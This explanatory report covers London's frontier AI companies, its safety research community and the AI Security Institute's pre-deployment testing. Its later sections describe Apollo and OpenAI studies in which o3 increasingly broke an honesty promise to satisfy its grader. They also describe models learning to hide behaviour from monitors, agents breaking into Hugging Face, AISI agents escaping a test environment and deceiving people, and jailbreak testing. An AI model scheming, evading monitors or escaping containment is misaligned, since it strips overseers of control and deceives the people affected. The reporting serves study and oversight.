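# London as a centre of frontier AI companies and AI safety work

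## How London became a base for frontier AI companies

London is Europe's main base for companies that build artificial intelligence. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in the city, and OpenAI and Anthropic have growing offices there. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the companies' models from London. A community of researchers who study how advanced AI could go wrong has developed alongside these organisations, and some residents have opposed uses of the technology through lawsuits and street protests.

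A frontier AI company, or lab, trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of control. Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do.

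People may call a city an "AI centre" because AI companies have offices there, because researchers there do the core work of designing and training new models, or because the people who own and direct the companies are based there. A city can have many sales offices but no research, or produce a great deal of research for owners on another continent. DeepMind is hard to classify because its headquarters and much of its research have been in London from the start, but its ownership moved abroad in 2014.

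### DeepMind, from start-up to subsidiary

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, had a doctorate in neuroscience from University College London (UCL). Legg, who worked on the theory of machine intelligence, met Hassabis at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Suleyman had worked in policy and charity. They wanted to build general AI, a system that could learn almost any intellectual task, when most academics thought the aim slightly disreputable. Their early investors included Peter Thiel's Californian firm Founders Fund.

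Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million (Business Insider, *DeepMind has moved into Google's new office*). The founders made the sale conditional on an ethics board to oversee the technology and a ban on military and intelligence uses. Google agreed to set up a board but never published its membership, so outsiders could not judge whether it restrained anyone.

In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that DeepMind's managers had negotiated for years for an independent legal structure, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google had ended the talks that spring. DeepMind was in a weak bargaining position because it depended on Google for computing power and on Alphabet, Google's parent company, for income. Its accounts for 2019 record that the Alphabet group waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts.

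In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI research team in California, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, which builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's AI products. The merger gave London more influence, because a chief executive in King's Cross now ran research on both sides of the Atlantic. But that research served Google's main commercial competition, and little remained of the earlier idea that DeepMind would operate independently of Google.

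Google bought the site of its new London headquarters in King's Cross in 2013, a year before it bought DeepMind, according to *The new Square Mile*, published when the offices opened in 2026. The project cost £1 billion and ran ten years late, according to Building's *Google's £1bn King's Cross headquarters to open this summer*. Google's *Platform 37 and The AI Exchange* explains that the building's name, Platform 37, refers to the railway station next door and to "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sae Dol in 2016. It also announces a public space for learning about AI. DeepMind shares the 11 storeys with other Google teams, according to *Google Names New London Headquarters 'Platform 37'* (2026), by the architects BIG. A wire story on Channel Africa described the building as the first outside the United States that Google wholly owns and designed.

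### What London decides and what California decides

Hassabis and his colleagues shape the research programme from London, where many of the people who carry it out, including safety teams, also work. Google, which answers to Alphabet's board in California, controls the budget, the computing power and the sale of the finished models. A dispute in 2026 tested this division of control when DeepMind's London staff objected to a customer.

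In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini inside classified military networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Staff at DeepMind also asked management to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, for about 1,000 people at the London office. They wanted Google to end the use of its AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military, and to set up an independent ethics body, much like the one DeepMind's founders had requested twelve years earlier. They also wanted an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds, and asked Google to restore a 2018 pledge against weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, which it had removed from its website in February 2025.

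Only CWU members at DeepMind voted on the bid to unionise, so headlines reporting a vote to unionise overstated what happened. Of those members, 98% backed the bid, but the union did not say how many voted. The company replied that there had been no vote to unionise, which was true of the staff as a whole.

On 19 May management turned the unions down but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters explained that if such talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can compel recognition. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that it had declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". Those are the subjects on which British law obliges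 an employer to bargain once the committee has ordered recognition, and they do not include military contracts or ethics boards.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that, by December, about 1,200 London staff were soon to vote on the union. Employees said the company's legal position was that they could negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts to work on. Steinhorn writes from the union's side and her sources still at DeepMind are anonymous, but their account matches what the company said in May. Under that position, winning the ballot would not give staff a legal say over who buys Gemini.

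They do have some informal power. The same employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries about losing researchers it cannot easily replace, and that it has made no layoffs in years. There is some evidence that pressure works on employment terms. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over the military contracts, published an employment agreement that barred staff from disparaging DeepMind for life. Staff warned that the clause could silence concerns about AI safety, and Google promised easier terms for new recruits, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Steinhorn later wrote that the company was looking at existing contracts too. Giving up a Pentagon agreement would be a much larger concession than rewriting London employment contracts, and nothing in the dispute so far suggests that London staff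 can force Google to make it.

Nolan's interviewees remembered a time when staff might have changed Google's decisions. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and the company abandoned it. Current and former staff said that layoffs and cost-cutting had since weakened their position. A third union, Prospect, is now trying to rebuild some of that influence across the company. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google agreed to let Prospect recruit in its UK offices, where more than 7,000 people work, just after a new law gave unions a right of access.

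### The American companies arrive

OpenAI opened its first UK office in mid-2023, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*. In February 2026 it announced plans to make London its largest research hub outside the United States, with a focus on developing frontier models. Its London research team had 30 people at the time, and the company had set no target for the team's growth (Bowden, 2026, *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London*). In April OpenAI employed around 200 people in London, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* (2026), so roughly one in seven did research; the others worked in areas such as engineering, sales, policy and customer support. The same article reported that OpenAI's European headquarters are in Dublin and that the company had just paused its main UK data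 centre project, citing energy costs and regulation.

The new office will have 544 seats, but reports of its size differ. OpenAI gave 88,500 square feet, as did Osborne Clarke (2026), its law firm on the lease, and Ashurst, the landlord's law firm. Ashurst specified that the space covers two buildings, Jahn Court and Brassworks. The property agent CBRE lists 95,500 square feet at Jahn Court alone in its *Central London Office Figures*. A different basis of measurement might account for the gap. The lower figure is safer, since the tenant and the lawyers on both sides of the lease agree on it.

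Reports also differ on whether the office is open. The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups* lists it among offices that had already opened. That appears to be a slip for "signed", because Tech.eu and RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* both reported the company's plan to open it in 2027.

Anthropic announced its expansion a few days after OpenAI did. According to Eastern Eye, it too had about 200 people in London in April 2026, and it took space for 800. The building, 1 Triton Square near Euston, has 158,500 square feet. Its owner, British Land, had refurbished it after Meta handed it back, and demand from life-science companies had since weakened, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI's office land grab*. Politics may also have contributed to the expansion. Anthropic had refused the terms on which other AI companies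 supplied the Pentagon, and the US government had responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk". British officials reportedly saw an opportunity and proposed a larger London office and a dual stock-market listing. Anthropic took the larger office, but the timing alone does not show that the officials persuaded it.

Microsoft is a clear example of an American company that came to London for people DeepMind had trained. Suleyman left Google in 2022, co-founded the start-up Inflection AI in California, and in March 2024 became head of Microsoft AI, the division that makes the company's consumer AI products and now trains its own models. A month later he announced a London hub led by Jordan Hoffmann, another former DeepMind researcher. Microsoft did not give the hub's headcount or floor area in the announcement, so it is hard to compare with other AI companies' offices there.

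Other companies have followed. The software company Databricks took 137,000 square feet in Fitzrovia for a regional headquarters, and Project Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's AI lab, has announced plans for a substantial presence in London (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic lands in London*).

### Counting the floor space

Most of the figures cited for a London AI boom come from property agents, and they differ. CBRE's *Central London Office Take-Up Rises in Q2 as AI Occupiers Drive Demand* (2026) puts AI lettings in the first half of 2026 at more than double the total for all of 2025. Knight Frank's count, reported in IREI's *AI firms lease more London office space*, shows a rise of about a third over the 2025 total. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand*, uses figures from a third agent, JLL. The Next Web did not say who compiled the series it published.

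| Count (square feet) | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRE | not given | 317,979 | 705,371 |
| Knight Frank, in IREI | not given | 500,000 | 661,068 |
| JLL, in Koopman | not given | less than half the 2026 figure | over 700,000 |
| The Next Web, compiler unnamed | 130,000 | 211,000 | 565,000 (January to April only) |

The counts for 2026 are similar, but those for 2025 range from 211,000 to 500,000, probably because the compilers disagree about which tenants are AI companies. The apparent growth therefore depends on which 2025 count is used. The 2024 figure of 130,000 is even less certain, because Knight Frank expected lettings in 2026 to reach double the 2025 level and four times the 2024 level, which implies about 250,000 for 2024.

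Estimates of AI firms' share of lettings also need caution. Koopman reported that AI firms took as much as a third of central London lettings in the second quarter of 2026. In CBRE's figures for that quarter, they took about 17%, and the entire technology, media and telecoms sector took only 27%. Over the half-year, CBRE's AI total was about 13% of the 5.5 million square feet recorded in BNP Paribas Real Estate's *Central London Office Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). That is a large share for an industry that took very little space two years earlier, but other tenants, including banks and law firms, still took most of the space.

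Anthropic, Databricks and OpenAI together took about 384,000 square feet, more than half of the space let to AI companies. Knight Frank's average AI letting was 22,795 square feet, which implies 29 deals in six months. The other companies' deals averaged under 11,000 square feet each, enough for perhaps sixty people at OpenAI's ratio of space to staff.

Floor space is a fair measure of how much companies expect to grow. Wiseman (2026), in *AI powerhouses are betting on London's future*, says that they are taking space for people they have not yet hired. Wiseman is an executive at British Land, Anthropic's landlord, and so has an interest in sounding optimistic, but the headcounts support the claim. Anthropic's April staff would fill a quarter of its new seats, and OpenAI's would fill a little over a third. Leases don't show how many of the eventual occupants will do research, or where the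 companies train their models. Lettings figures also leave out the largest AI building, Platform 37, because Google owns it. The building has 60,400 square metres (about 650,000 square feet), according to BDP's *Platform 37*, which is nearly as much as all the AI lettings of early 2026 combined.

### Whether the newcomers help London's own firms

People who welcome the influx argue that AI companies do better near one another, because researchers can change jobs without moving house, some leave to start companies, and investors come looking for them. Koopman cites a count of 86 AI-related foreign investment projects in London since 2025, against 28 in Paris, which came second in Europe. Across Britain, AI companies had raised $6.7 billion in 2026 by April, against $8.2 billion in the whole of 2025, according to Dealroom figures in Eastern Eye. Neither figure shows that the American offices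 caused the growth, since both would look much the same if the Americans had come to a city that was already doing well.

The counterargument is that the newcomers hire people whom local firms need. Dan Hyde, who runs the executive-search firm Erevena, told The Next Web that their hiring was making it harder for start-ups to recruit top talent. Recruiters notice such changes early, but they also profit from a tight labour market, and The Next Web published no pay data alongside his warning. His claim is plausible, since few start-ups can match what Anthropic pays.

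Competition for offices is easier to document. Fewer than 1% of the best offices in the City and the West End are vacant, against a long-run average of 7% to 8%, and West End rents have risen 68% in six years, according to City AM's *Tech firms sign for 400,000 sq ft of London office space*. But Penningtons Manches Cooper found rents falling by as much as 19% in older, less well-placed buildings. Start-ups that don't need the best offices can rent in those buildings, but they have no similar alternative when hiring machine-learning researchers.

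Some of London's best-known AI companies provide evidence for both sides. Wayve, which develops self-driving software, began in Cambridge in 2017 and later moved to London. In 2024 it raised $1.05 billion in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, with Nvidia and Microsoft taking part. Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters, was co-founded by a UCL professor, Lourdes Agapito. It raised $200 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion, in a round led by GV, Alphabet's venture-capital arm. Both companies have bases in or near King's Cross, close to the employers said to be draining them of talent. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, has grown faster than either. Two Polish founders, one of them a former Google engineer, started it in 2022, and investors valued it at $11 billion in February 2026. Its parent company is American, and its leadership is split between London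 and New York.

These firms support the claim that London companies can raise large sums and stay in the city as they grow. They are weaker evidence against the claim that local companies are outbid for researchers, because companies worth billions can afford to hire them. Any harm would fall on firms of ten or twenty people that never became well known, and nobody has counted those. The funding rounds also make it harder to treat these firms as "local" rivals of large foreign companies, since SoftBank, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet now own stakes in them.

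Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, ran into serious trouble in early 2024, two years before the rush of American office leases, so those offices were not the cause. It was short of cash, its founder Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive, and leading members of the original research team left. Several of them founded Black Forest Labs in Germany. New investors rescued Stability AI that summer and installed new management.

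A lawsuit then showed that little of the company's central work had happened in Britain. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the company in London for training Stable Diffusion on Getty's photographs, but dropped that claim during the trial in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, ruling that a model that does not store copies of the pictures is not an "infringing copy". It found only limited trade mark infringement, where some early versions of the model had reproduced Getty's watermarks. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

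## The AI safety research community in London

London's AI safety researchers differ most in how much access they have to frontier models. Those who work for the company that trains a model can study its training data, unfinished versions and internal workings. Independent organisations see what the company agrees to show them, often a nearly finished model for a limited time. People in training programmes mostly work on models that anyone can download or use through a public interface. Fees, donations and investment fund the independent organisations, and charitable donors usually cover much of the cost of the training programmes.

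### Google DeepMind's safety agenda

DeepMind's safety teams in London and California share an agenda. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets it out for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers thought such systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they preferred methods that developers could quickly add to current training over theoretical guarantees that might come too late.

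They sort risks mainly by who, if anyone, intends the harm:

- **Misuse:** a user tells the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, for example by helping a hacker attack a power grid.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend, for example by giving answers that convince its human overseers but that it knows to be wrong. The authors use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that the system has merely learned.
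- **Mistakes:** the system does harm without knowing it, for example by overloading a power line that it does not know needs repair.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

The agenda covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes, and they think structural risks need new norms and institutions that a developer cannot create alone. They warn that competitive pressure could lead companies to cut corners on safety, but their technical programme includes no remedy for that pressure.

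DeepMind tests whether a model has dangerous abilities that people could misuse. If it does, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, restricts and monitors access, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. The first defence against misalignment is better training. People cannot reliably judge work beyond their own ability, so the researchers want AI systems to help them judge it. The second defence is security measures that would limit the damage if the training failed.

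Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (latest version 3.1, April 2026) turns much of this into company procedure. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI research. A model would reach the highest level for AI research if it could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked" levels. One applies when a model understands its situation and can get round basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

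Staff test a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company, and test later versions if their abilities have grown enough to matter. An "alert threshold" is meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model crosses it, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, usually with more safeguards. If they decide that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be just to change the alert threshold. Once a model reaches the critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must accept it before the company releases the model. For the AI research levels, the same rule applies to high-risk uses inside Google.

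The framework does not name that body, and its governance section is one paragraph long. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The company may also treat the added risk of a release as low if a rival has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, so its standard could fall with its competitors'. The thresholds therefore commit DeepMind to a review but leave it wide discretion over what to do next.

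Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how the company applies the levels. In October Google concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research but not yet significantly accelerating it from end to end. The report also covers independent outside testing for each of the three kinds of misuse.

DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have adopted more modest aims. In 2025 they cut back work on sparse autoencoders, a method of splitting a model's internal activity into readable parts, after simpler tools did better on a practical task. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, presented "pragmatic interpretability" at a London workshop in March 2026. He has given up the goal of perfect understanding and wants methods that help explain how a model behaves in a particular evaluation, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).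 His colleague Stefan Heimersheim reported that training a model against a detector of deception can backfire. Shah and colleagues had similarly warned that a model trained against a monitoring tool may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

### Apollo Research and its work with OpenAI

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, or covertly pursue aims their developers or users did not intend. It started in London in May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. It said at the time that it had some starter funding but was $1.4 million short for its first year. It operated under the legal umbrella of Rethink Priorities, a research charity. One of Apollo's early grants came from Open Philanthropy, which lists it as *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a major funder of AI safety with roots in effective altruism (EA),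 a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, an American type of for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing faster than a non-profit could meet. The new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer and raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y. Donors still support its governance work and part of its research. Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission before other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first mission director.

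Apollo has published two notable studies with OpenAI on how training affects scheming. In September 2025 they reported an attempt to train OpenAI's models not to scheme. Covert behaviour became rarer in tests but did not disappear. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2025 study also found the training carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

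In the second study, Højmark and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to aim for whatever their grader rewards. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model to score higher. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims to do good work behaves the same as one that aims only to score well. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded one behaviour while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another, and the other set reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and measured how closely their behaviour matched what the grader supposedly rewarded. They put the claims in training documents because a capable model might treat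 an odd claim in its instructions as false or as a sign of a test.

They applied the method to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The early version broke the promise in 40% of runs when the documents implied that the grader rewarded completion, and in 24% when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For the late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

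To check whether the late version had simply become more suggestible, the researchers also tested conflicts that did not involve the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader on trivial style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents set two other parties against each other, its behaviour changed comparatively little during training. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Its behaviour shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

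The o3 figures come from a version of the model without the safety training that OpenAI gave the released one, and the upward trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The results are good evidence for the narrower conclusion that training a model to be more capable can also teach it to do what its grader rewards against its developer's wishes.

Christopher Summerfield, of Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is more sceptical of research on scheming. At the March workshop, he argued that its methods can be circular and compared the research to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when hopeful researchers read too much into the animals' signs. Højmark and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their main result is a difference between two rates, which does not depend on reading intentions into a model's words. But they designed their tests to force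 a conflict, so the results cannot show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

### Whether Apollo is independent

UK AISI argues that outside evaluations are more legitimate when the evaluator has no conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test. Apollo only partly meets this standard. It could not have done the o3 study without OpenAI, which supplied unreleased versions of the model and some of the study's authors.

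Companies generally pay Apollo a market rate to evaluate their models, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result and does not take separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation. These rules remove the most direct incentive to be lenient with a client, but Apollo still has a reason to want the next contract. There are few possible clients, and Apollo Research's *About Apollo* states that the organisation ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025, so Apollo could not easily replace a client that left.

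Apollo's commercial product, Watcher, may reduce that dependence. It monitors AI coding agents for other businesses, which gives Apollo income from outside the frontier labs. But Apollo's front page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, also carries praise from OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. This shows that good relations with a client are part of how Apollo presents itself, though it does not show that Apollo is biased.

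Access to models is a harder problem for outside evaluators than money. The company usually decides how long they get with a model before release, and some get less than a week while others get more than twenty working days. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that even a thorough test of the finished model may come too late, because signs of scheming could appear during training and no longer be visible by the end. Apollo wants outsiders to test intermediate versions, inspect the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Developers could do this themselves, but they have little commercial reason to look for well-hidden scheming, and their evidence is too confidential for the public to check. Apollo admits that its proposal is hard to start, because companies have little reason to open their training to evaluators who lack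 proven methods, and evaluators need that access to develop them.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, gave another reason for earlier testing in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". An incident that July supported his point. OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Apollo argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It called for evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

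Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in recommending them. They would give Apollo more information but also make it more dependent on the companies, which could withdraw access and would want strict confidentiality. Apollo points out that financial auditors already handle secret information, but the law requires large companies to have an auditor, whereas an AI company can usually choose whether to invite Apollo in. At the March workshop, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University proposed a partial answer, in which independent verification organisations would check AI systems against safety standards and give assurance to regulators and the public.

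Apollo published o3 results that were unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that Apollo can reach its own conclusions. However, outsiders cannot know which studies a company declined to allow. For now, the companies determine which models Apollo can examine, how early and how closely.

### LISA and the way into the field

Apollo was one of the first tenants of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office and research centre near Old Street that opened in September 2023. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who run LISA, chose London partly because many capable people there could not or would not move to California. Its members include small organisations, training programmes and individual researchers, some of whom work remotely for universities or companies elsewhere. Members get desks, meals, talks and help with visas. Long-term residents pay rates that depend on their circumstances,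 and a limited number of short-term visitors stay free of charge. LISA also seeks donations.

An advisory board drawn from the member organisations, with Hobbhahn among its first members, helps to choose new residents. The criteria include research record, agreement with LISA's mission and "cultural fit". Fox and colleagues recognised the danger of groupthink and promised to support a wide range of research, but selecting for cultural fit could work against this.

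A software engineer who wants to enter the field might begin with an online course from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit and LISA member that teaches the basics of AI safety. The engineer could then attend ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp at LISA that teaches the machine-learning engineering needed for safety research, and afterwards apply to LASR Labs, a full-time research programme in the same building.

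LASR Labs ran its summer 2026 programme for 13 weeks, with a stipend of £11,000. Applicants took a skills assessment and had an interview. Participants spent the first week comparing possible projects, then formed teams of three or four and had 12 weeks to write a research paper. LASR's supervisors have usually come from DeepMind, AISI and leading universities. MATS, a mentoring programme, holds its main cohorts in Berkeley, California, and lets selected researchers continue their projects at LISA for several months. Someone who completes either programme could then apply for jobs at Apollo, AISI or an AI company, perhaps with a reference from someone who already works there.

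LASR reports that 90% of its past participants have gone on to work in AI safety or security. That is a good record, but the figure does not show how many would have done so without the programme. LASR looks for people who want to join a technical safety team within a year, and it selects those who already do well on its tests. If 70% of equally able applicants found such work without attending, the programme would have raised the rate by 20 percentage points. LASR could better estimate its effect by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected, or by choosing at random among borderline candidates.

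Even that comparison would not show whether the programme enlarges the field. Fox and colleagues wrote that there were too few safety jobs, so many strong graduates of programmes like MATS struggled to find one. Where jobs are scarce, training may help one candidate take a post that another would have filled. The training would still do some good if the better-trained candidate did better research.

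### Conferences and universities

Many people in this community first met through effective altruism. EA London is the movement's local network, and EA Global London is a conference where people look for jobs, grants and collaborators. LISA has hosted a follow-up session for EA Global attendees and a talk by Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement.

The London Alignment Workshop is more technical. FAR.AI, a Californian research non-profit, held it on 2 and 3 March 2026 for more than 200 researchers, policymakers and industry experts. Speakers included people from DeepMind, AISI, Apollo and UCL. Robert McCarthy of UCL warned that models are rapidly getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which would leave human monitors less to read.

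London's universities give safety research a base outside the companies and EA donors. UCL is strong in machine learning and has close ties to DeepMind. Imperial College works on formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system will obey a stated rule. Imperial and King's College London have used public money to train doctoral students in "safe and trusted" AI. At the London School of Economics, related work is mainly in philosophy and policy, including Jonathan Birch's research on how to judge whether an AI system might be sentient.

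### The benefits and risks of a close community

The main argument for such a close community is that it speeds up research. Fox and colleagues claimed that London's researchers and policymakers were all within 30 minutes of one another. A trainee can learn from a DeepMind supervisor which ideas have already failed, and an evaluator can ask a colleague across the room to look for flaws in an experiment before spending weeks on it. These benefits are plausible, especially in a young field where many failures go unpublished, but nobody has measured how much faster the research goes.

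The same connections can narrow the field's thinking, because people who share funders, teachers and an office may come to share assumptions about which risks matter. Open Philanthropy helped to start Apollo, Apollo's head advised LISA, and LASR's alumni have gone on to work at Apollo and Coefficient Giving. Zhijing Jin of the Max Planck Institute told the March workshop that AI safety research had blind spots around democratic values and harm to society and politics. A community that forms around testing and improving models may also give too little attention to campaigners such as PauseAI, who think companies should stop building more powerful ones.

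Researchers moving into the companies creates another conflict of interest. LISA counts it as a success when Anthropic or DeepMind hires a resident, which is reasonable if safety work inside those companies matters most. But a researcher who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to criticise it gently now. There is no clear case of this softening a finding in London, and Apollo's o3 study is some evidence against it. The stronger worry is that job prospects influence which questions researchers choose to ask. Academics with public funding are freer to ask awkward questions, but they usually have the least access to the companies' models.

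## Government testing and policy advice in London

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is an evaluator, not a regulator. It tests AI models and reports the results, but it cannot set conditions on their sale or punish companies that break them. It tests only models that companies choose to share and has no legal power to demand them, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains.

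Ministers have considered changing this. In March 2025 they told MPs that they still had an "ambition" to legislate on the most powerful AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when an MP asked in July whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, the medicines regulator can check an AI tool that reads scans, and the data protection regulator can act if a chatbot leaks personal records. But no British regulator is responsible for approving the general-purpose model underneath both products before its release.

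### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

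AI Now, an American research institute critical of the technology industry, objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory that came with the change. It argued that frontier models have security weaknesses, so using them in defence could create new dangers. AISI's testing changed little under the new name, because it had worked on biological and cyber risks from the start. AISI also continued some work on wider social questions, including a large study published in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people.

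The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI, is now its director, and Nate Burnikell is its director of research. Its budget was about £66 million a year until October 2026, when the government announced another £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say what period the new money covers, so the annual increase is unclear.

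The same package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models, and Google DeepMind and the London company Basecamp Research will be partners. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. They will also make a British security laboratory reliant on models that American companies control.

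### Hiring specialists on civil-service pay

The law requires the civil service to recruit on merit through fair and open competition. Its normal pay scales are far below what AI companies offer, and AISI narrows the gap with an allowance for technical skills. AISI's 2025 job advertisements offered the most senior specialists up to £145,000, about half of it from the allowance. A frontier company can pay several times as much, including shares.

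AISI therefore competes for staff by offering early access to leading models, substantial computing power and a say in government policy. It also describes its structure as closer to a start-up's than a government department's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that this approach has worked, and the number of recruits from the leading companies supports their view. Keeping those recruits may be harder. Geoffrey Irving, who came from DeepMind to be AISI's chief scientist, had left the post by October 2026.

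### How a pre-deployment test works

In a pre-deployment test, an outside body evaluates a model before the company releases it. AISI and the company first agree on which version AISI will see, for how long and under what confidentiality rules. The company then gives AISI a private connection to a nearly finished model. It may also supply a version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so that testers can measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

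Staff build most of the tests in Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluations. Each test has tasks, a set-up that gives the model instructions and tools, and a scoring method. In a typical cyber task, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer on a sealed network and find a hidden piece of text. Testers run the task many times because a model may fail once and succeed on the next attempt. They then compare the success rate with those of earlier models and sometimes of human experts.

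A separate team attacks the safeguards by looking for "jailbreaks", ways of wording or disguising a request that get a model to give help it should refuse. In a December 2025 report, AISI said it had found jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of harmful requests in every system it had tested, although some recent systems took much more effort to break.

AISI then sends its findings to the company, which can fix the problems, delay the release or go ahead regardless. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. A reassuring result is weaker evidence than a worrying one, since a model that fails a task in a week of testing might succeed with better tools or more time.

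In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had escaped their test environment, invented human identities and used them to try to deceive people. Moody (2026) counted the incident among three major escapes by AI agents. AISI published its own report on the incident, but no outside inspector was required to check its precautions.

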